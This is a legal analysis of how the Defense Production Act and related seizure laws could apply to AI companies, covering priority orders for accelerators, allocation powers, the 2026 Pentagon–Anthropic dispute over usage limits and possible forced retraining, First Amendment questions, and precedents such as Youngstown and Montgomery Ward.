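The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extension of priority ratings* requires a company with a rated order to place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill that order, and those suppliers must do the same. This requirement is called flow-down. For example, a contractor with a DO order for a ship's navigation system must put the same rating on its order for semiconductors. A company can leave the rating off purchases below $125,000 or half the government's simplified acquisition threshold, whichever is greater, if the goods will arrive in time anyway.

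Flow-down works best for parts that go into a finished product. Production equipment and plant expansion need separate permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security also lists "computers when not used as production items" among the purchases for which a company may have to request permission, so a cloud company that wanted new chips to serve the Pentagon could not assume that the Pentagon's rating covered them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requests for priority rating authority* sets out how to apply when the lack of such an item is likely to delay a rated order. For production equipment, permission covers buying or leasing, but the company can lease only from someone who is in the leasing business or willing to lease.

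Commerce's regulation also excludes energy, which the Department of Energy handles, and some communications services. So a cloud company can't get more power by passing a Commerce rating on to its electric utility.

The $10,000 fine and one-year prison term apply only to a person who "willfully" breaks a Title I requirement, according to the U.S. Code's *Penalties*. A company that rejected an order in good faith on a listed ground, but was wrong, would have a strong defense to prosecution, though a court could still order it to perform. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) parallel rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies*, provides for injunctions both to stop a violation and to enforce compliance.

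A company can instead ask Commerce for an adjustment or exception. Commerce has 25 working days to answer, and the company then has 45 days to appeal a refusal. If an order lasts 90 days, more than a third of that time could pass before the company gets its first answer.

### An order for 30,000 accelerators

Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models, and customers have booked all of them. The Pentagon places a DX order for 30,000 accelerators for 90 days starting 1 October. If the order arrives on Tuesday 8 September, the company must accept or reject it by 22 September.

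If none of the existing bookings has a rating, customers using 30,000 accelerators must give them up. The regulation does not rank unrated customers, so the company can choose which ones to displace based on its contracts or commercial interests. It has to displace them only if it cannot otherwise meet the date. If it could bring 10,000 new accelerators into service before October, or postpone some work that had no deadline, it would displace fewer customers.

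The result changes if some of the bookings are already rated. Suppose 15,000 accelerators serve DX orders, 65,000 serve DO orders and 20,000 serve unrated customers. To fill the new order, the company would take all 20,000 from the unrated customers and then 10,000 from the DO orders. If earlier DX orders occupied 80,000 accelerators instead, the company could free only 20,000. It would have to reject the order as written and offer the earliest date on which it could supply all 30,000.

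The order amounts to 64.8 million accelerator-hours (30,000 accelerators × 24 hours × 90 days). At an assumed market price of $3 an hour, the Pentagon would pay $194.4 million. The cloud company's income might hardly change, since one paying customer would replace others. The displaced customers would suffer most of the harm, and the DPA shields the company from liability to them for complying with the order.

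The effects differ a good deal depending on which company receives the order:

| Recipient | What it would supply | Who would wait | What the Pentagon would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Use of its models | The lab's customers, its own research, or other customers of its cloud company | The lab's usual price for model use |
| Cloud company | Time on 30,000 accelerators | Unrated customers, possibly including labs | $194.4 million at $3 an hour |
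| Chipmaker | 30,000 new accelerators to keep | Buyers expecting the next deliveries | $1.05 billion at an assumed $35,000 each |

A lab could probably refuse an order for accelerators alone if it has never rented them out. But it would have to accept an order for the use of a model it already sells, even if this took the computing power of 30,000 accelerators. If the lab needed more capacity to fill the order, it would send a DX order to its cloud company, which would displace other customers, perhaps including rival labs. However, the Pentagon's work might fit on the lab's existing machines if the lab stopped a training run, and the regulation is unclear about whether the lab must do that before taking capacity from others. Commerce could settle this with a directive.

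An order to the cloud company could stop a lab's training run even though the lab received no order. The lab could save its progress and resume after 90 days, or try to rent elsewhere. Officials might be tempted to use such an order to slow down a particular lab, but a rated order has to support an approved program, and a buyer may not use one to get more than it needs or to get delivery sooner than necessary. If the Pentagon left the 30,000 accelerators idle, the lab would have good evidence that the order had another purpose.

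An order to the chipmaker leaves existing clusters running but delays new ones, because the chipmaker must divert chips to the Pentagon, even finished ones that are ready to ship to an unrated buyer. The Pentagon would then need a building, power and networking before it could use them. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, and priority ratings have no legal force outside the United States. The Pentagon has arrangements with 16 countries that let it request priority delivery from their companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands among them, but not Taiwan. A rating could therefore change who gets an American company's chips without making a Taiwanese factory produce them faster.

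### Allocation orders

Allocation would let officials spread the burden of meeting defense needs across suppliers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions*, Commerce can use it only when priority orders cannot meet those needs, or when relying on them would severely disrupt normal supply for a long time. Commerce must first write a plan that identifies the approved program, the resources and suppliers, the quantities, the duration and the likely effect on the civilian market. It must distribute the burden equitably and may not make any supplier give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. It also can't ration at the retail level, so it could not limit how many questions each subscriber asks a chatbot.

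An allocation order takes one of three forms.

A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived. If five cloud companies had 500,000 accelerators between them, a 6 percent set-aside would reserve the 30,000 that the Pentagon wanted. The company in the example would reserve 6,000 of these, instead of supplying all 30,000 under a rated order.

A directive requires a company to do or not do something. Commerce can use one to make a company stop or reduce production of an item, stop using certain services or facilities, or divert them to another purpose.

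An allotment sets the maximum quantity that may go to a specific use. For example, Commerce could allot up to 5,000 accelerators to a program that analyzes satellite images.

Every allocation order must have start and end dates. Commerce can send it to a named company or publish it in the Federal Register for a whole class of companies. The recipient can't refuse it on the five optional grounds that apply to rated orders. If the recipient can't comply fully, it must tell Commerce immediately and do as much as it can.

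Directives come closest to a power to stop AI development, since an order to stop using a facility could cover a data center in the middle of a training run. But Commerce may use its allocation power only to deal with a shortage of something that national defense requires. It could direct a cloud company to move accelerators from a commercial training run to a military program that lacked them. An order to stop the run because the new model might be dangerous would not relieve a shortage if the accelerators were left idle. An order against one lab alone would also be hard to reconcile with the duty to distribute the burden equitably.

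### How governments have used these powers

The Korean War is the main precedent for allocation. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) recounts how the government rationed aluminum, copper and other critical materials between military and civilian production. The Controlled Materials Plan, which began in July 1951, covered much of American heavy industry. Every quarter, officials divided steel, copper and aluminum among programs, and manufacturers received allotments for what they planned to build.

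The government intervened more briefly and on a much smaller scale during the California energy crisis. On 19 January 2001, the day before he left office, Bill Clinton invoked section 101 to make natural gas companies keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility that suppliers feared would not pay. George W. Bush extended the measure, which lasted less than three weeks in total. The buyer was a private company, so the government does not have to be the customer. By analogy, officials could try to make a cloud company keep serving a lab whose model an approved defense program needed. According to the U.S. Code, the energy power in subsection (c) remains in effect after the DPA expires unless Congress expressly provides otherwise. During a lapse, the government might still be able to get priority for power-plant equipment even though it could no longer place new priority orders for chips.

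During the pandemic, the government used both its priority and allocation powers. In April 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services placed a rated contract worth about $489 million with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. The same month, FEMA issued an allocation order restricting exports of respirators, surgical masks and gloves to keep them for domestic use. Officials later gave vaccine contracts priority, and in 2021 Congress provided $10 billion for DPA work on medical supplies, covering purchases and new production as well as priority orders. The pandemic orders show that the government can apply Title I quickly outside the traditional defense industry. But they responded to an obvious physical shortage, which officials might find harder to demonstrate for AI computing.

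James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has found that the government has barely used allocation since the Korean War. An official drafting an allocation order for accelerators would therefore have few modern examples to copy, and a judge would have few precedents. Rozenshtein reports that Baker considers the statute's broad wording the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". The long disuse does not repeal the power, but it would help a company argue, under the major questions doctrine, that officials were claiming a sweeping new authority over the AI industry. The government would reply that Congress wrote section 101 specifically to direct the economy.

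To use allocation, Commerce would have to explain why ordinary rated orders could not meet the need without severe disruption. That would be hard in the example, where a single rated order obtained 30,000 accelerators within weeks. The case for allocation would be much stronger if the Pentagon needed several hundred thousand, because taking them from one or two cloud companies could shut down services that hospitals, banks and other government agencies depend on.

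## Compelling a company to change its terms of use or retrain a model

A rated order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) normally gets the government a product that a company already sells, on the company's usual terms. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without two limits on how the military could use them, and one official spoke of making the company change the models too. The Pentagon dropped the idea within days and never issued an order, so no court had to decide whether the DPA allowed it.

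### From the January memorandum to the February posts

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit that followed, US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But it had always included the two limits, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human.

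In fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's internal AI platform, officials told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. The demand became general policy on 9 January, when the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, issued a strategy memorandum calling for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

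In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each limit. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but said current models were too unreliable to control them and would endanger troops and civilians. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of any person's life. A contract that allowed every lawful use would therefore allow this one. Anthropic added in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that it had never tested Claude for either purpose.

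The Associated Press reported that the Pentagon said it had no interest in either use. It objected to letting a supplier decide what was allowed. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who led the negotiations, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. Amodei said that, as far as Anthropic knew, the limits had not held back the military's adoption of its models. By both sides' accounts, the argument was more about who would decide what the Pentagon could do with Claude later than about anything it was already doing.

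Hegseth and Amodei met on Tuesday 24 February. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on an undisputed account of the meeting by Anthropic's head of policy, who was there. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might instead use the DPA to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

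Press accounts of the DPA threat differed. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) described a threat to use the software whether or not Anthropic agreed. In Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), a senior defense official said the idea was to force the company to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. A source quoted by Michigan Public (2026) raised the possibility of canceling the $200 million contract, which the Pentagon could do without the DPA.

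By Thursday officials seemed to be retreating from the DPA. The Pentagon's chief spokesperson, Sean Parnell, didn't mention it when he posted that the Pentagon would end the partnership and designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if the company did not cooperate by 5:01 p.m. on Friday. Amodei refused the same day. He called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company rejected what the Pentagon had called its "best and final" offer. *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the company said it was not walking away from negotiations.

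At 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, before the deadline, Donald Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) promised to challenge the designation, and the court held it unlawful in August.

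The two posts still included some compulsion. Hegseth declared that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Neither man cited a law that would require Anthropic to keep working. The posts lacked a rating and the other elements of a rated order, so they could not have created a duty under the DPA's priority rules. Anthropic had already offered to help with a transition, and the question of whether it could be forced to keep working did not come up.

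### The same model without the contractual limits

If the Pentagon had invoked the DPA only to remove the two limits from the contract, it could have argued that it was asking for nothing new. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce the policy by technical means or see the Pentagon's prompts. Removing the two limits would not have changed Claude's weights or how it responded.

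The government could first try the priority power, as Rozenshtein explains in his analysis of the threat. Anthropic would answer that the Pentagon was rejecting its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", one of the optional grounds for refusing an order. The two limits had been in every version of the Pentagon's policy, which makes them look well established. Officials could reply that Anthropic had bargained over most of its other restrictions, so its terms were never fixed. The Pentagon can't override this ground for refusal but Commerce can, so Hegseth would have needed Commerce's help to carry out his threat if Anthropic had relied on it.

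The allocation power is worded more broadly. It lets the President allocate "upon such conditions, and to such extent as he shall deem necessary or appropriate". On the government's reading, one such condition could be that Anthropic drop its limits.

Anthropic would argue that the limits are part of the service it sells. It doesn't offer Claude to anyone for mass surveillance of Americans, so on this view the Pentagon would be demanding a new product, not just new terms for an existing one. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation wording arguably favors the government.

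That advantage may be smaller than the word "conditions" suggests. The statute's conditions apply to allocating something, which ordinarily means dividing it among users. An official rationing aluminum might give a manufacturer 500 tons on condition that it build aircraft with them. Rewriting a supplier's contract with a customer who already has the product is different. Commerce's regulation also reserves allocation for shortages, and the Pentagon was not short of Claude. Officials might have claimed a shortage of unrestricted models on classified networks, where Axios reported that Claude was the only one in use. But xAI had just agreed to supply its Grok model for classified work, and the Pentagon was negotiating with OpenAI and Google. The shortage requirement is not in the statute's allocation clause, so the administration could rewrite the regulation, but it could hardly do so in the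 three days from Tuesday to Friday.

Winning on this demand might also have given the Pentagon less than it wanted. Since Anthropic could not block a prohibited use, an order removing the limits would mainly have protected the Pentagon from a claim that it had broken the contract. The order would not have changed what Claude had learned to refuse, so if the model refused to help select targets, it would still have refused after the contract changed. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into a similar problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix it.

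### A retrained model without its safeguards

Retraining would deal with the refusals, but a retrained model is much harder to describe as the same product on different terms. Anthropic has to train a new version of Claude instead of patching the old one like ordinary software. The Pentagon and cloud companies then test the new version before anyone uses it in operations. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) argues that trained safeguards shape how a model reasons, and that removing them produces "a fundamentally different system" with unpredictable behavior in high-stakes settings. This argument fits a demand to retrain the model better than a demand to change the terms of use, because the two limits in dispute were terms of a contract.

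The government could reasonably reply that Anthropic already adapts models for government use, and that officials were ordering more of the same service. The company trains Claude Gov, a family of models for national security customers that has fewer restrictions than the commercial versions. Anthropic would answer that making a model more willing to analyze foreign intelligence is a different service from removing its safeguards.

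A defense consultant suggested to Axios that Anthropic could argue that the DPA speeds up the supply of commercially available products, while the Pentagon's Claude is custom software. That argument seems weak because officials routinely place rated orders for mine-resistant vehicles, which have no ordinary commercial market either.

If a retrained Claude is a new product, the case depends on whether the DPA can make a company supply something it does not make. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security think it can, according to Baker, whose work Rozenshtein cites. The statute gives them some support, because its test for compelled acceptance is whether the President finds a company "capable". A company can be capable of making something it has never sold. General Motors, for example, was a carmaker when it received its ventilator contract in 2020.

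Baker reads the act more narrowly. If Congress had meant to make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily supply, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The major questions doctrine also favors a narrow reading. General Motors is an imperfect precedent because it had already announced that it would help a ventilator maker increase production. Joel Dodge, an attorney at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that the government had never used the DPA to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service.

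Commerce's regulation gives Anthropic a more immediate defense because it lets a company refuse an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". Commerce can override that refusal, which suggests the department believes it can sometimes order a company to make a product that is new to that company. But a regulation can't expand the power the statute grants, so if Baker is right, a Commerce directive would fail too.

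The DPA's definition of "services" may be the government's best textual support for compelling a company to retrain a model. The definition includes the development of a critical technology item, and officials could describe retraining Claude that way. This would probably establish that model development is a service under Title I. It would not settle whether a company must perform a kind of development it has always declined to do, because the definition does not specify who can be made to perform a service.

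Drafting the order would also be difficult, because the Pentagon would need a way to tell whether Anthropic had complied. An order for "Claude without any safeguards" would be too vague. Officials would have to list the requests the new model must answer and the error rate they would accept, for uses that Anthropic says it has never tested. The company could try in good faith and still miss the target. The DPA can't make Anthropic's researchers stay, and a judge who wanted to punish a poor result would have to distinguish sabotage from a training run that went badly.

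A court would probably be more willing to uphold an order for an adapted version of Claude Gov, which is close to what Anthropic already supplies, than an order for a model with its safeguards removed. The less the requested model resembles anything Anthropic has supplied, the more the government has to rely on the word "capable".

### The Apple cases

The nearest precedent for ordering a technology company to undo its own protections is the FBI's effort in 2015 and 2016 to obtain court orders requiring Apple to help unlock iPhones, including by writing custom software. The FBI relied not on the DPA but on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers. A magistrate judge in the Eastern District of New York refused one request, concluding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer"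 (quoted in Rozenshtein).

Forced retraining resembles the Apple case because the government would be making a company design something new against its will, which is more intrusive than requiring it to deliver finished goods. Apple's engineers would have had to build software to defeat security features that the company was selling to its customers, and Anthropic's would have to build a model without the safeguards that the company considers essential.

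But the All Writs Act fills gaps and does not itself authorize the government to compel production, whereas Congress wrote Title I of the DPA to compel it. The New York court's reasoning would help Anthropic only if a court first agreed with Baker that the DPA's power doesn't extend to products a company doesn't make. Otherwise, Congress has granted the authority the government lacked in Apple's case. The procedure would also be worse for Anthropic, because only a judge can issue an order under the All Writs Act, while officials can issue a rated order themselves and leave the company to sue.

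No appellate court ruled on the main question in the Apple cases. In the best-known case, the FBI withdrew its request after an outside party found a way into the phone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California.

### Whether training a model is speech

Even if the DPA allowed the government to force a company to retrain a model, the First Amendment might prohibit it. The government generally can't make people express a message they reject. A lab decides what its model should say, what it should refuse and which values should guide its answers. Lee and colleagues think a model's trained values are arguably expressive choices. If so, an order to remove Claude's guardrails on surveillance and autonomous weapons would make Anthropic express values it opposes.

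Supporters of this argument can cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation is protected expression. The case concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms moderate posts. By analogy, a lab that trains its model not to write certain answers is deciding what its product will convey, just as a platform does when it programs its feed to leave out certain posts.

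The analogy is limited because a platform selects among posts that already exist, while a lab sets a model's general tendencies and the model then composes answers that nobody at the company has seen. Several justices in *Moody* questioned how far the protection extends. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that when a platform hands its moderation decisions to AI, their connection to a human being's right to speak may weaken.

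The Pentagon's use of Claude makes Anthropic's position even harder to defend. On a classified network, Claude's answers go to the officials who asked for them, and no public audience would mistake them for Anthropic's opinions. Some outputs, such as a ranked list of possible targets, would be more like the workings of a machine than a statement. The government could argue that it is buying a tool for its own use and is entitled to specify how the tool works. Anthropic's best reply would be that it objects to being made to create the message at all, whoever reads it. The speech argument against forced retraining therefore seems plausible but unsettled. It would be weak against an order that only removed contract terms, because the model itself would not change.

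Anthropic has a stronger First Amendment argument based on the government's motive. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the company was engaging in protected speech when it explained its limits to the Pentagon and the public. The holding covers what Anthropic says about the limits, but does not settle whether the limits themselves, or the training of a model, are speech. Still, it would make a DPA order vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge if the evidence showed that officials had issued the order to punish a company for criticizing them.

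### What a threat can achieve without an order

Baker has observed that having a possible power available can give the government enough leverage to get a result "through consultation without invoking the law". Threatening to use the power avoids most of the difficulties above. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic without a finding, an approved program or a directive from Commerce. He also didn't have to choose between the two demands, and the uncertainty may have helped him because Anthropic's lawyers had to consider the worst version.

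A company that receives an order can challenge it in court. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest, because willful refusal is a crime, and to immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which judges sometimes grant within days. If the government has only threatened to issue an order, a court has no order to suspend, and the company has to decide whether to give in before it knows what the law requires.

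The leverage failed against Anthropic, which refused, and the Pentagon turned to measures that did not need the company's cooperation. The effect on other labs is harder to measure. Rozenshtein wrote on 25 February that other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI for classified work, but they could have done so because of the January memorandum and the value of the contracts, not the DPA. On 27 February OpenAI announced its own agreement, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said respected prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and preserved human responsibility for the use of force. Lee and colleagues conclude that the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI the terms it had punished Anthropic for requesting. They also note that OpenAI built its protections into its technical systems instead of demanding contractual prohibitions, so the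 two deals may have differed in how much control the supplier had over use, the point that mattered most to Hegseth.

Threats can also hurt the government. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports Senator Elizabeth Warren's warning that using the DPA as a weapon against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind the act. The administration has reason to care, because it needs Congress to keep renewing the DPA. The threat also damaged the Pentagon's case in court. The judge treated Hegseth's proposal to invoke the DPA as evidence that he did not regard Anthropic as a danger, since the proposal implied that the company was essential to national security.

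## Taking possession of a company's facilities

The DPA no longer lets the government take over a company that refuses an order. The original Title II allowed the President to requisition equipment and condemn land and buildings for defense, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. If Anthropic had defied a DPA order in February 2026, officials could not have used the act to occupy its offices or run its servers.

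### The two surviving seizure laws

Two other laws still allow seizure. One is section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act (50 U.S.C. 3816, *Utilization of industry*), the 1948 law behind the military draft. The other is a wartime power in the title of the U.S. Code that covers the armed forces (10 U.S.C. 4882, *Industrial mobilization*). Older commentary cites it by its former number, 10 U.S.C. 2538. Under both laws, the government must place an order first and can take possession only if the company doesn't fill it.

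| | Section 18 | Title 10, section 4882 |
|---|---|---|
| When the President can use it | Whenever he determines that prompt delivery is in the interest of national security | In time of war or when war is imminent |
| What he can order | Articles or materials that Congress authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program | Necessary products or materials that the company usually makes or could make |
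| Waiting period | For orders above $25 million, notice to the Armed Services Committees and 60 days of continuous session | None |
| What permits seizure | The company refuses or fails to give the order priority, deliver on time, or supply the right kind, quality or quantity | The company refuses to give the order priority, make what was ordered, or supply it at a reasonable price set by the department |
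| What the government can take | Any plant, mine or other facility of that company | A plant that makes, or could readily be converted to make, arms, ammunition or necessary supplies for the armed forces |
| Payment | Fair and just compensation for goods, and rental for the facility | The same |
| Penalty | For willful refusal or failure, up to three years in prison, a $50,000 fine, or both | Up to three years in prison and a fine under the general criminal code |

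Section 18 is the more useful of the two in peacetime because it requires neither a war nor a declared emergency. It also covers a company that "fails" to deliver, so a lab that tried in good faith but missed the deadline could lose possession of its facility, though its executives would not have committed a crime. The title 10 power covers only companies that refuse. That law does not define when war is "imminent", and a judge would probably be reluctant to second-guess the President on this.

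Congress added the waiting period to section 18 in 1973. The text still lets either chamber block a large order by resolution, but such vetoes have no legal effect under the Supreme Court's *Chadha* decision. The notice and waiting requirements probably survive because they can work without the veto, though no court seems to have decided this. The order for 30,000 accelerators in the earlier example would cost $194.4 million, well above the limit. If the Pentagon notified the committees on 8 September, it could not place the order until after 7 November, more than a month after the computing time was due to start. Congressional breaks of more than three days would delay the order further.

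The government could place a $20 million order without giving notice. Under the section's wording, a company that refused the order could lose possession of a data center worth billions. But if officials split a large purchase into several small orders to avoid the wait, a lab could argue that they had evaded the limit.

A section 18 order must include notice to the company that the order is being placed under that section. The section also requires the President to consult the National Security Resources Board, but a 1953 reorganization abolished both the board and the duty to consult it, so an order is not defective for lack of consultation. According to a note in the U.S. Code, Executive Order 12742 delegates the authority to place orders, but the note does not mention taking possession, so it would be safer for the President to sign a seizure order himself.

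### The steel seizure of 1952

The main precedent on seizing facilities without statutory authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In late 1951, during the Korean War, the United Steelworkers and the steel companies could not agree on a new contract. President Harry Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, and the union postponed its strike. In March 1952, the board recommended terms that the union accepted and the companies rejected. The union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

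A few hours before the deadline, Truman signed Executive Order 10340, which directed Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman told Congress the next morning that the only other way he knew to prevent a shutdown was to grant the companies a large price increase that would wreck his controls on inflation. He cited no specific statute in the order, only the Constitution, the laws of the United States in general and his position as commander in chief.

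Truman could have used any of three statutes. Under section 18, he could have ordered steel for the armed forces and seized mills that failed to deliver it. Title II of the DPA was still in force and let the government condemn property, but the government's lawyers called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let him seek an injunction delaying the strike for up to 80 days. While debating that act, Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed the government to seize plants in such emergencies.

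The companies sued, and a district judge blocked the seizure on 30 April. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling by six votes to three on 2 June, 55 days after Truman's order. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that the President could seize the mills only if an act of Congress or the Constitution gave him the power, and that neither did. Command of the armed forces did not let him take private property to stop labor disputes from halting production, which Black called "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

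Justice Tom Clark, who agreed with the result, noted that the government had never explained why it did not use section 18. Seizure under a statute could be quick. In September 1918, the government served a compulsory order on an enameling company in Pennsylvania and took its plant the same day. The 1973 waiting period would now prevent a same-day seizure for a large order.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual starting point for disputes about presidential power. He described three situations:

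- The President acts with express or implied authorization from Congress. His power is then at its greatest, and a challenger has a heavy burden.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result may depend more on events than on legal theory.
- The President acts against the express or implied will of Congress. He can then rely only on whatever constitutional power remains after subtracting the power of Congress over the subject.

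Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already legislated on when and how the government could take industrial property. Seizing a lab would fall into the first category if officials followed section 18 exactly. It would probably fall into the third if they acted without first placing an order or took things the section does not cover. The government might argue for the second category because Congress has never legislated on taking over AI companies, but Congress had not authorized Truman's method either, and the Court did not treat that silence as permission. Title II, one of the statutes Jackson relied on, has since expired, but letting a seizure power lapse is weak evidence that Congress wanted Presidents to seize property without statutory authority.

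*Youngstown* does not rule out all emergency action by the President without authorization from Congress. Justice Harold Burton did not decide whether the President could act alone in the face of an imminent invasion or threatened attack, and Clark thought the President could do so in a grave emergency if Congress had provided no procedure for handling it. The government would rely on those opinions if, for example, an enemy were using a lab's servers to attack the power grid.

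### How possession worked at Montgomery Ward

Seizures were common during the Second World War. Lawfare counts more than four dozen seizures in labor disputes, usually at companies making war materials. One of the most controversial targets was Montgomery Ward, a department store and mail-order company. It had supplied the Allies with goods ranging from tractors and auto parts to work clothes (HISTORY.com Editors, 2009, *FDR seizes control of Montgomery Ward*).

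Franklin Roosevelt used the Smith-Connally Act of 1943 to seize Montgomery Ward's properties. The act grew out of a coal miners' strike, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. In April 1944, Montgomery Ward refused to obey a War Labor Board order about union representation in Chicago, and Roosevelt told his Secretary of Commerce to seize its headquarters there. Two days later, soldiers carried the chief executive, Sewell Avery, out of the building. The government returned the properties after an election settled which union represented the staff. The company kept defying the board, and in December Roosevelt had the Secretary of War take over its properties across the country. In *Statement on the Seizure of Montgomery Ward Co. Properties*, Roosevelt accused the company of failing in its responsibility not to disrupt war production.

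The government used its possession of Montgomery Ward to enforce labor decisions, but it did not become the owner, and the company continued to exist. Truman planned to interfere even less with the steel companies. Their presidents would serve as operating managers for the United States, and their existing managers would keep running the mills unless Sawyer decided otherwise. This arrangement depends on cooperative managers, because soldiers could remove a lab's chief executive, as they removed Avery, but could not run the lab themselves.

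The Montgomery Ward case is also the closest precedent on whether a data center counts as a facility. The Smith-Connally Act covered a "plant, mine, or facility" equipped to manufacture, produce or mine articles or materials, and the company argued that it didn't qualify because it ran shops. In 1945 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the December seizure under the statute. The Supreme Court later vacated the ruling as moot because the government had returned the properties, so it isn't binding precedent, though a judge could still find its reasoning persuasive.

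### Whether the government can order a model

To use section 18 against a lab, an official would first have to order something the section covers. It mentions articles and materials but not services, and selling access to a model looks like supplying a service. Title I of the DPA expressly includes services, and officials regularly use its priority power to buy software and IT services, according to Lawfare. A lab would argue that Congress knew how to include services and left them out of section 18.

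The government could try to avoid this problem by ordering a copy of the weights on a physical drive. A drive is an article, but the Pentagon would mostly be paying for the data on it. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that "articles" in a tariff statute meant material things and did not include digital files sent electronically. That decision helps a lab resist an order to transmit its weights, although it concerned a different law. It would help less against an order for a loaded drive. No court has decided whether a model is an article or material under section 18. The title 10 law covers "products", which describes a model more naturally, but the President can use it only when war is under way or imminent.

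Section 18's exclusive-use test is another obstacle, because a lab's general-purpose models have millions of civilian users. The government would reply that the test concerns what Congress authorized the Pentagon to buy, and that a copy bought with military funds for a military network is exclusively for the armed forces. That argument seems strong for a version the lab makes only for the Pentagon, but weaker for access to the same model everyone else uses.

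### Data centers that the lab owns or rents

A data center that belongs to the lab would probably count as a facility. Section 18 covers any "plant, mine, or other facility" capable of producing the goods, and treats a facility as capable if it is already "producing or furnishing" them. If a model is an article, a data center that trains it produces it, and one that supplies it to customers arguably furnishes it. The Seventh Circuit has applied similar words to a retailer, which also helps the government. A lab could reply that the words "plant" and "mine" limit "other facility" to places where people make or extract physical goods. This objection is stronger under the title 10 law, which covers only plants that can manufacture arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies". No court has applied either law to a data center.

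Rented machines are a bigger obstacle to seizure. Section 18 lets the government take a facility "of such person", meaning the company that received the order and did not fill it. Suppose the Pentagon orders a model from a lab that rents its computing power from Amazon. If the lab refuses, the government would seem unable to take Amazon's building, because Amazon has not refused an order. The government could reply that section 18 orders go to any person "operating" a facility, so a facility can count as the lab's even if the lab does not own it. That is plausible if the lab leases and controls an entire building, but much less so if it rents part of a cluster that other customers share. The title 10 law fits a leased building slightly better, since it applies when the person "owning or operating" the plant refuses.

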